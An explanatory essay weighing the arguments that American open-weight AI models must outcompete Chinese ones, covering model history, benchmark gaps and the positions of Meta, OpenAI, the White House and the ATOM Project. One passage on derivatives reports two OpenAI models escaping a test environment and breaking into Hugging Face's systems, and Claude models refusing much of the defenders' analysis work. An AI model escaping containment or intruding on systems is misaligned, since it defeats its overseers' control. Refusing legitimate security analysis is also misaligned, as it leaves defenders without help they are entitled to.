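# Arguments that American open-weight models must outcompete Chinese open-weight models

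## What open-weight models are and how China came to lead in them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them while the model processes vast amounts of text, until it can predict and so produce text (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run and modify the model. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, have weights that stay on private servers, so outsiders can use the models only through the company's own service or a licensed host.

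In 2023 and 2024 the open models that most developers built on came from Meta, an American company, and Mistral, a French one. By 2026 most came from China. Meta, OpenAI, the White House, a campaign called the ATOM Project and a coalition of technology companies have responded with much the same argument, that the United States should make better open models than China does. They argue that developers everywhere build on the best model they can download, and that the country whose models they choose gains influence over other people's technology, a stronger research base and some protection against depending on a rival. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) summarizes the central premise: people will adopt the best models whatever their country of origin, so American open models that matched the Chinese ones would spread around the world.

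### What a download allows

How easily a person can run downloaded weights depends on the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at half a byte per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer can hold in memory, so most people who use a model that large will rent it from a hosting company. Smaller models can run on much simpler hardware. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and needs no signal. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and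 Brand, 2026).

A person with the weights can also inspect them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research into how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters, which paying to use a closed model does not provide. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

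Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task or behaviour. The existing model is called the base model, and the result is a derivative. Models adapted in other ways, such as by compression, are also derivatives. It can be unclear whose model a derivative is. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts most open models. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, which refused much of the work, and then turned to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia, an American chip company, had compressed.

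Finally, people can copy and share the weights, so a developer cannot recall a release by deleting the original. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can later open a closed model but cannot close an open one. The company also cannot monitor the model's use for abuse, and its fixes reach only users who choose to install them. Nor can it keep in place the training or filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the ease of disabling external filters as a basic difficulty of managing such models, and Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. But permanence is also a large part of the appeal for users, because a supplier cannot withdraw a model they already hold or raise the price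 of running it on their own machines.

### From closed to fully open

Openness comes in degrees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, but Moonshot has not published everything used to produce them. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Switzerland's Apertus is close to fully open. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code.

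Companies and politicians often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also asks AI developers to disclose how they assembled their training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none met this requirement. The terms have become easy to confuse. When Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model as "fully open-weights", it was describing the weights, not claiming that the model was fully open in the stricter sense.

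People disagree about whether the difference matters. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot examine. Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that most users get what they want from the weights alone (lower cost, control, the freedom to customise) and do not want to reproduce the training. Frank is probably right about most businesses. Landay's concern matters more for buyers who need to know what a model learned from and for scientists who study training. The competition between the two countries is mostly between open-weight models.

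### From Llama to Qwen and Kimi

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, considers the largest version of Llama 2, released in mid-2023, the first open model to come close to the best closed models. Mistral, a French company, soon began releasing open models too. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 open language models, find that Europe then led in adoption for a time because of just two Mistral models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In January 2024, 58% of new derivative models were based on European models.

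The United States took the lead with Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, and its more popular successor, Llama 3.1, released in July. Lambert and Brand attribute the models' success to a permissive licence and a range of sizes. By August, 44% of new derivative models started from a Meta model. The largest Llama 3.1 was also close to the best closed models at the time.

The shift toward Chinese models began in September 2024, when the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 and developers who had been adapting Llama and Mistral models began to adapt Qwen instead. In December another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released V3, which passed the best American open model on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, followed in January 2025 and drew attention well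 outside the field.

China led in quality before it led in use, and its total downloads overtook America's only in the summer of 2025. Lambert and Brand think the lead in quality helped to cause the lead in use. When every open model is free, people tend to take the best one, so a small edge in performance can become a large edge in adoption. The timing is consistent with this, but most of Qwen's downloads are of small models, and the relative quality of the largest models is weak evidence of why people chose the small ones. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes and updates them often, which may explain as much of the lead in use as quality does.

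Meta's answer, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen 3, and met with a weak reception. It did not halt Meta's decline. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, Meta's share of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand could measure fell from 37% in January 2025 to nothing a year later. (Their data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so "nothing" means that Llama had dropped out of the ten.)

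On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They soon overtook all of Mistral's models combined in downloads, and the larger of the two was far more popular than is usual for a model of its size. This suggests that developers were still interested in American open models. But the release did not stop the rise in Qwen's share of new derivatives, which reached 69% in February 2026.

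Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the Chinese lead hard to ignore in Washington. The company unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. American companies were already responding. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released its first open-weight model, Inkling, two days earlier, and Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family. Moonshot published the weights of the improved K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December.

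Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that American export controls help explain why Chinese companies give away models that are so expensive to make. The controls, in force since 2022, limit how many advanced chips Chinese laboratories can get. A company that cannot serve all its customers can publish the weights and let hosting firms elsewhere serve them, while still selling access of its own. This explanation fits the subscription freeze well. Chan does not think the controls are the only reason, and they cannot be, since Mistral and Meta released weights without any such shortage. OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight families, but they keep their most capable systems closed, so their best models have never competed with China's as open-weight models.

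### Which models lead in December 2026

The argument that American open models must outcompete Chinese ones differs from the more familiar argument that America's best models of any kind must stay ahead of China's. It concerns only models that other people can download and build on. The United States now trails China in these, though it leads in the most capable models overall, which are closed.

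*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the clearest comparison, using a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. For several important open-weight releases, Raschka also measured the time between a closed model first reaching the same score and the weights becoming public.

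| Open-weight model | Country | Weights public | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The table covers only a handful of releases, but among them the best American open model is more than twice as far behind the closed frontier as Meta's was in 2024, while the Chinese models have moved closer to the frontier. By 3 December, a month after its release, K3.1 Pro had slipped to 93 days behind. Ergo was 177 days behind, so the leading American model trailed the leading Chinese one by about three months.

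Amazon's own announcement also shows the Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, ahead of Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks. Ergo wins on all three of Amazon's internal tests. Amazon considers these more objective because it kept their data out of training, which is a real advantage over public tests, whose questions can leak into any model's training data. But Amazon also wrote the internal tests, based them on its own businesses, and built Ergo for that kind of work. Ergo was also faster than K3.1 Pro on Amazon's internal software tasks and cost about 10% less per task. A buyer might reasonably prefer Ergo for those reasons, though K3.1 Pro still has the better claim on general capability.

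The size of closed models' lead over open-weight models depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October to rely mostly on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Some of the widest gaps are in scientific work. On a set of research tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%. On a benchmark of ordinary terminal tasks, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* put the model just behind Claude Opus 5.5, while Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark independently and placed K3.1 Pro first. The gap between American and Chinese models is wider in Arena's rankings, which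 are based on votes. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the third week of November, versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the top three places and the highest Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd.

None of these measures gives China the overall lead, so someone who cares only about the most capable system could see little cause for alarm. The case for American open models needs a further premise, that much of the world will not use the most capable system. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes an AI investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. That is a guess by someone with money at stake, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough, since a cheaper model is often adequate for tasks such as summarising documents or answering routine customer questions.

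Raschka's figures also show that the United States trails China in open models despite having the ability to match it. At the start of September, two months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, Anthropic had a model at the same level. If Anthropic had published that model's weights, the United States would have caught up with China in open models the same day, but every Chinese laboratory would also have gained access to the model.

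## The case from influence: Meta, OpenAI and the White House

Meta began to warn that foreign AI models could become the world's standard in early 2024, when China was still far from leading in open models. Neither Meta nor the advocates who followed it set out the reasoning step by step, but their statements add up to something like this:

1. Developers around the world will build many of their products on open models, whether or not American companies supply them.
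2. Their choices will converge on a few models, which will become standards that are costly to abandon.
3. The country that produces the standard models will gain commercial, technical and cultural influence.
4. Therefore, the United States should supply the open models that developers choose.

Suppose a Brazilian company builds a tool for hospitals on Alibaba's Qwen. Its engineers fine-tune the model on medical text, learn where it makes mistakes and write software around it, so Qwen becomes the easiest choice for their next product. If enough companies do the same, hosting firms and chip makers will make sure Qwen runs well on their equipment, which gives the next company another reason to pick it. Alibaba could then win customers for its cloud service, decide which technical features everyone else has to support, and shape how thousands of products answer questions about politics and history.

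Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the influence is worth more than what the United States gives up by publishing models that China can also download. American companies also have to be able to win users by making better models. Banning Chinese models in the United States would not achieve the same thing, because it would not stop the Brazilian company from using Qwen.

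### Meta's case for an American standard

Meta first used the argument to oppose regulation. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, was gathering views on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Meta told the agency that a restrictive approach might let technologies from other countries "become the global norm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in an interview that others would fill the vacuum. The agency eventually recommended monitoring open models without restricting them, according to Ramaswamy and Perault's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026).

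Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a fuller case that July in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published with Llama 3.1. He compared AI with Unix, an operating system that several large companies once sold in closed versions. Linux, a free alternative that anyone could modify, eventually displaced most of them, and Zuckerberg expected open AI models to do the same. To the objection that open releases help China, he replied that China would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive American start-ups, universities and small businesses. This reply treats the added risk of releasing models as small, which depends on theft being easy. If a closed laboratory can protect its weights for even a year, publishing them gives a rival access that it would not otherwise have had during that time.

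In November, Clegg (2024) made the national argument explicit in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He predicted that a global open standard for AI would emerge, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not", and that it would become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing and finance. He therefore argued that America and other democracies had an interest in American open models succeeding over models "from China and elsewhere". He also announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies. Lockheed Martin was already using it to generate code, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan military operations.

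Clegg's only evidence for the prediction is the comparison with Linux and Android. Both became standards, which shows that open technology can spread almost everywhere, but they are much weaker evidence that the country of origin gains influence. Linus Torvalds began Linux as a student in Helsinki, and it has not given Finland power over the world's servers. Google does have power over phone makers through Android, but much of it comes from the app store and other services that Google keeps closed. Huawei lost access to those services for its new phones when American sanctions cut it off from Google in 2019, but it could still use Android's open code.

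American companies gained more from Linux than anyone else did, because they built the largest businesses on it. A defender of the argument could cite this in reply, but it suggests that a country can benefit greatly from an open standard it did not create. American companies could in principle benefit from Qwen in the same way.

Language models may also be easier to replace than operating systems. Within about two years, developers moved from Mistral's models to Meta's and then to Alibaba's. Many hosting services offer different models through the same interface, so a developer who has not fine-tuned a model can sometimes switch by changing a line of code. A developer who has fine-tuned one has more to redo, but can often reuse the training data. Meta's own recent arguments also support this view. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, quotes Zuckerberg's claim in an August 2026 essay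 that people "always want to use the most advanced models", or the most advanced at a given cost. He concluded that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable and that delaying American releases by a month could be dangerous.

This fits badly with the premise that standards are hard to abandon. If two months are enough for users to switch models, China's present lead in open models is less of a permanent threat than Clegg's comparison with Linux implies. The United States could retake the lead with one good release, but it would have to keep releasing good models to hold it.

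Some of the investment around a model may outlast the choice of model. Brookings points to the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and directs it through a task. The developer of a closed model will build only a few harnesses, while anyone can build and sell one for an open model. Many harnesses designed for one family of models would give people a reason to stay with it. But many harnesses work with several models, and Meta has not shown that its own developers were reluctant to leave. The Japan Times (2025) described DeepSeek's success as a test of Zuckerberg's strategy of having new products built on an American model, and by 2026 Meta had lost most of the position it was defending.

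### OpenAI's appeal to "swing states"

OpenAI took up the case in the summer of 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published the same day, explains the release, largely in terms of governments. OpenAI helps American allies and partners build AI infrastructure through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, and it presented gpt-oss as a way to extend that infrastructure on "US-led rails". Countries that do not let sensitive data leave their territory could run the models locally. Good American open models would also give "swing states", by which OpenAI seems to mean countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology, a reason to choose America's.

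OpenAI explains more clearly than Meta how a popular model might become more popular. When many developers use the same model, each can use the others' improvements and fine-tuned versions, which makes the model more attractive to newcomers. Economists call this a network effect. The mechanism is real, and the large number of Qwen derivatives is consistent with it. But much of the software that developers write for running and training open models works with both American and Chinese models, so improvements to it help open models in general and do not tie developers to either country's models.

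OpenAI then claims that the country with the most widely adopted models "shapes the global standards that others follow", and that AI models are a form of soft power, which is a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction rather than force or payment. It gives no example of a standard that changed because a country's model was popular, or of a government that moved closer to the United States after adopting an American model. OpenAI treats the claim as obvious. It may be true, but whether adoption has brought China any influence is partly an empirical question.

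China's government seems to hope for something similar. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke in favour of openness at an AI conference in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish an AI cooperation organisation based in the city. American officials can reasonably take notice when a rival government invests in a strategy. But governments have often spent money on prestige projects that won them few friends, and offering training places or founding an organisation is different from releasing a downloadable model.

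OpenAI's offer to these countries is also in some tension with the influence argument. OpenAI promises governments local control, which would survive a quarrel with Washington. Yet Brooks and Fang, in an opinion piece for The Hill that urged the new Trump administration to practise "open-source diplomacy", wrote that open models could create "lasting dependencies" on American talent, capital and industry. The best way to reconcile the two claims is probably to say that the dependence lies outside the weights. A government that builds its services on gpt-oss can run the current version forever, but may come to rely on OpenAI for the next version and on American companies for chips, hosting and advice.

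Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, described a Chinese version of this in Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China*. He warned that if American companies fell behind, Chinese firms could dominate with open models optimised for Huawei's chips. His argument is more convincing than the general appeal to soft power because he identifies who would profit. If the most popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips, a company choosing a free model would have a reason to buy them. But the danger depends on that hardware advantage, because a Chinese model that runs just as well on Nvidia's chips produces sales for Nvidia.

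Ramaswamy and Perault, who work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, extend the argument to values. They think AI competition is shifting from who has the best model to who has the best platform for building models, and that whoever supplies the platform can influence the "incentives and norms" of everything built on it. Their figures, including an estimate that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, support the premise that developers will build on whatever open models are available. They conclude that the United States will lose influence over the values in AI systems if the trend continues, but they give no example of an open model's supplier exercising such influence.

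Gpt-oss was a cautious attempt to win developers over. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that OpenAI declined to compare it with DeepSeek or Qwen on benchmarks and left that to outsiders. This was an odd choice for a company arguing that the world should build on American models, since developers choosing between gpt-oss and Qwen needed that comparison. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, noted that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the design, so it didn't reveal the techniques behind its closed models. OpenAI wanted gpt-oss to be good enough to attract developers without giving away what made its best models better, and each aim limited how far it could pursue the other.

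### The AI Action Plan

The White House had made open models part of national policy two weeks earlier. The section on open models in the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with three benefits unrelated to China. Start-ups can use the models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them with data they cannot send to an outside company, and academics need them for rigorous experiments. The White House adds that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". It reasons that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research worldwide" and therefore have "geostrategic value".

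The White House makes a narrower claim than Meta or OpenAI. Clegg predicted that a global standard was likely whatever America did, while the White House says only that open models could become standards in some fields. That is easier to defend, but the plan offers no evidence that becoming a standard would give a model geostrategic value. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, so the administration recognised that the cultural part of the argument could be tested.

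Nathan Lambert, who cowrote *The ATOM Report*, discussed the plan in his newsletter, Interconnects, and observed that start-ups were mostly building on Qwen while larger companies were more hesitant to adopt Chinese models. That hesitation doesn't fit the influence argument's usual assumption that developers choose the best model regardless of where it comes from. If large companies will accept a slightly worse model to avoid a Chinese one, American labs can win those customers without overtaking China. They would have to compete more directly for start-ups and for users abroad who may be as wary of America as of China.

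The plan recommends five actions to support open models:

- Create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without the long contracts that large cloud companies often demand.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme.
- Prepare that programme to operate on a lasting basis and reach more researchers.
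- Publish a new national strategy for AI research and development.
- Bring companies and other interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

These would help people who use open models or do research on them. None of the five pays a company to train a competitive model or tries to persuade developers abroad to use one, though another part of the plan covers exporting American AI to allies. The White House says that whether to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", so the government set a goal it could not reach unless companies chose to help. A week after the plan endorsed his argument for open models, Zuckerberg, their most prominent American advocate, was becoming less sure about releasing Meta's own. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs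 to be 'careful'*).

According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the support for open models was unexpected. Some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared, and Chinese researchers had reportedly used Llama to develop military applications. The plan includes no guidance on how to weigh the benefit to China against the influence that open models might bring.

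Officials became more emphatic after Moonshot released Kimi K3. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called its performance "concerning" and warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He used the warning to argue for light regulation, but the argument is weak for open models. The American companies with the strongest models keep them closed for commercial reasons, which lighter rules would not remove. In August, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted American open models to be a top choice around the world. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that the White House had by then excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing.

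### The industry letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 also led officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort, and he reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X.

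The signatories make four main arguments for open weights. Organisations can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier-model prices for every task. Competition among model developers, cloud companies and application makers lowers prices. Customers keep control of their data and do not become locked into one supplier. Finally, more people can look for a model's weaknesses, and defenders against cyberattacks can use tools as capable as the attackers'. The signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as legitimate. They ask the government to expand access to computing and invest in shared datasets and tools.

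The letter never mentions China. Its closest reference is a warning that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". In the summary of its article on the letter, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026), the South China Morning Post wrote that the companies warn against driving users to Chinese AI. Many signatories may well have that fear, but they did not express it in the letter.

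The omission matters because almost everything in the letter applies to Chinese models as well. A factory in Ohio that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers also gets the low price, the control over its data and the freedom to switch suppliers. The signatories say that American leadership depends on whether AI "diffuses into every sector" of the economy, and Chinese open models can help with that too. The letter therefore gives good reasons for the first premise of the influence argument, that people will want to build on open models, but very little support for the claim that the models' country of origin matters.

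A statement about beating China might also have attracted fewer signatures. The first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and the Linux Foundation, but also the French company Mistral. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by late July, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has about 270 names and essentially the same text. By then, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel, SpaceX, Germany's SAP and Siemens, Japan's Sakana AI and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo had joined.

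Anthropic did not sign. In a reply published by the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever calling for a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control. He disputed the claims about safety, and he rejected the importance of influence through adoption more directly than any other company leader in the debate. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He wrote that whether the models are open is "irrelevant" to this danger, as is their use by American companies, because China could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army.

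Amodei is right that popularity with developers is weak evidence of military power. But the influence argument is about a different kind of power, and China could gain both. The disagreement is mostly about priorities. Someone who shares Amodei's fear will care most about China's access to advanced chips, while someone who fears a Chinese standard will care most about whether developers can download a better American model.

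### What the advocates stand to gain

The advocates' positions often match their business models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run AI models. Cloud companies can charge for hosting a model that its developer gives away, and Amazon began charging for gpt-oss the day it was released. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which benefit from free models and light regulation, and Sacks is also an AI investor.

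Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI or Anthropic when models become cheap, and it does not want to depend on a competitor's model. Its patriotic argument has also been useful. Clegg's statement of November 2024 came just after reports that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, and Fortune (2024) interpreted it partly as an attempt to present Meta's approach to open AI as the correct one. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's renewed support for open models as a way to regain momentum after disappointing releases and to win political support. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay also asks for looser policies on distillation and training data, which would help Meta whether or not anyone abroad adopted its models.

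OpenAI's interests are more mixed. Gpt-oss gave it a product for customers who could not or would not use its cloud service, and an answer to critics who said it had become too closed. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company was "on the wrong side of history" on open models. But strong open models from other companies threaten the prices OpenAI can charge for its closed ones, so signing the July letter carried some risk. Anthropic faces the same threat and gains commercially when people worry about open models.

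The advocates' interests don't show that their argument is wrong. Nvidia would profit from more open models even if the whole letter were true, and anyone who ignored all interested parties would have to ignore Anthropic too. Some of the advocates' positions also go against their narrow interests. In 2026 Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models, which compete with Meta's, and said the goal should be for American ones to be the best in the world. Their interests matter more for the third premise, that the producing country gains influence, because the advocates have offered little evidence for it beyond their own assertions. An investor's claim that start-ups use Qwen is easy to check against download data, but it is much harder to check a company's claim that adopting its product spreads democratic values, and the company has a strong incentive to believe it.

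The argument also tends to treat a gain for an American company as a gain for the United States. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but thinks that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. That is too strong, since users would benefit from free models and the American government might gain something too. But any influence from a Meta standard would belong to Meta first, and the company would not need Washington's permission to withhold its next model.

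## The case from research and supply: the ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert was training open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, when he published *The American DeepSeek Project* in Interconnects in July 2025. He argued that the United States had the best AI models but was losing its influence over the future direction of research.

Few academics can afford to train a large model from scratch. Researchers usually test new ideas about training by modifying a published model and measuring the results, which they can't do with a closed model. Research therefore concentrates on the best open-weight models, and by 2025 more and more of these were Chinese. Lambert thought China would probably contribute to the next breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the design published by Google researchers in 2017 that underlies today's leading language models.

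He proposed building a fully open American model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, and releasing its data, code and training logs. He put the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. He wanted fully open models in 2027 to match the best models of 2025, a less ambitious goal than matching the best of 2027.

Lambert also had a goal unrelated to China: to prevent a few closed, profit-seeking companies from owning the only technology good enough to build advanced products on. A fully open model from Switzerland or Canada would help with that as much as an American one.

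Fine-tuning a Chinese model would have been much cheaper. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had done this with R1, but Lambert thought that fine-tuning could not fix many of the practical problems with Chinese models. He worried, among other things, that nobody could ever prove that a Chinese model would not insert vulnerabilities into the code it wrote, though he thought it very unlikely that one would do so in the near future. But nobody can prove this about an American model either, so the objection is a reason to prefer American models only for people who already trust American developers more.

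### The proposal and its supporters

In August 2025 Lambert relaunched the idea as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. It is a public campaign consisting of an essay and a list of signatories, and Lambert was not raising money or founding a lab. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* recommends at least one American lab with more than 10,000 leading GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The project's website now recommends "multiple labs" of that size. Both versions count at least five Chinese labs whose open models equalled or beat the best American one.

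The essay does not give a price for the chips, but if a GPU rents for two dollars an hour, 10,000 of them would cost about $175 million a year, or $350 million over two years. One lab would therefore fit within Lambert's July estimate, but several would exceed it. The essay also calls for models of 100 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, with smaller versions down to phone size, built by teams of fifty to a few hundred people.

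Lambert insists on concentrating the chips in a few places. Dividing them among a hundred universities would help many small projects, but no university could train a leading model with its share. In Interconnects he made the same criticism of the National AI Research Resource, the federal programme that the White House wanted to expand. It gives modest amounts of computing to many researchers, which he supports, but it does not produce strong open models.

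The ATOM Project's original essay compared Meta to a lone runner racing five Chinese competitors. In November 2025 the project added a list that weakens this comparison, putting the number of labs releasing good open models at about twenty in each country. However, the project also found that many of the American labs offered smaller models under more restrictive licences. America by then had many labs but lacked large models that people could use freely.

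Notable signatories include Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face; Ali Farhadi of Ai2; the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning; Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the programming library PyTorch; and Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. Some would gain from the proposal, since Ai2 trains fully open models and Hugging Face hosts them. Academics would gain too, though mainly through better material for their work. Sebastian Raschka, whose comparison of American and Chinese models appears above, also signed. His support for the campaign is little reason to doubt the scores in that comparison, because he took them from Artificial Analysis.

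In the essay, Lambert asked for results within 6 to 12 months. Amazon released Ergo after 16 months, with only its weights open. American companies have started to supply the large open models he wanted, but not the data and code he considers essential for science.

### Whether the country of the model matters to research

The White House, Meta and OpenAI would be content with popular American weights. Lambert also wants labs to publish their full training methods, because he is trying to revive the practice of sharing research as well as supply models. He argues that American labs built their lead by sharing their work, that they largely stopped around 2022, and that Chinese labs took up the practice. If he is right, an American company that releases weights and keeps its methods secret will win some users from Qwen but do little to bring research back.

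His first step, that researchers follow the best open models, is plausible, but it is less clear that the country supplying the models gains much from this. If an American student finds a better training method while working on Qwen and publishes it, Anthropic can use it as soon as Alibaba can. The transformer is an awkward example for Lambert because Google published it, but OpenAI made the first hugely popular product from it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba later built their models on it. American companies did very well out of the transformer, perhaps because they had the money, chips and engineers to exploit it, and those advantages don't depend on which open models researchers use.

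Alibaba would still gain from researchers who know Qwen well, because they will find its faults and make tools for it, and some may want to work for the company. The American student also depends on Alibaba's decisions about what to release and explain. These are real disadvantages for the United States, though smaller than the loss of research leadership that Lambert describes.

Full openness also helps competitors more than releasing weights does. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) points out that most of the computing behind a frontier model goes into research and development rather than the final training run. Because China's leading labs all publish, he thinks they may save money by learning from one another and so keep going for longer than outsiders expect. By the same reasoning, a fully open American lab would save Chinese labs money. That is a serious drawback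 for anyone whose main aim is to beat China, though someone who wants better science everywhere can welcome it.

### The argument from interrupted supply

A second argument for American models is that companies and researchers who build on Chinese models rely on developers who could stop publishing them. Those developers might also attach new conditions to their licences or keep their best models for paying customers, and the Chinese government could force them to do any of these things. This argument applies even if China gains no influence.

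*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says that Western start-ups use each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model as a stronger base for their products, a source of synthetic training data and a teacher for smaller models. If the releases stopped, Sequoia writes, existing products would not break, but "they will fall behind". *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, similarly warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

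This is in tension with the influence argument, whose advocates fear that China will keep giving models away. Both views can be right if China first makes others dependent and then threatens to cut them off. But a cut-off would send developers looking for other models, and China would lose much of the influence it had gained.

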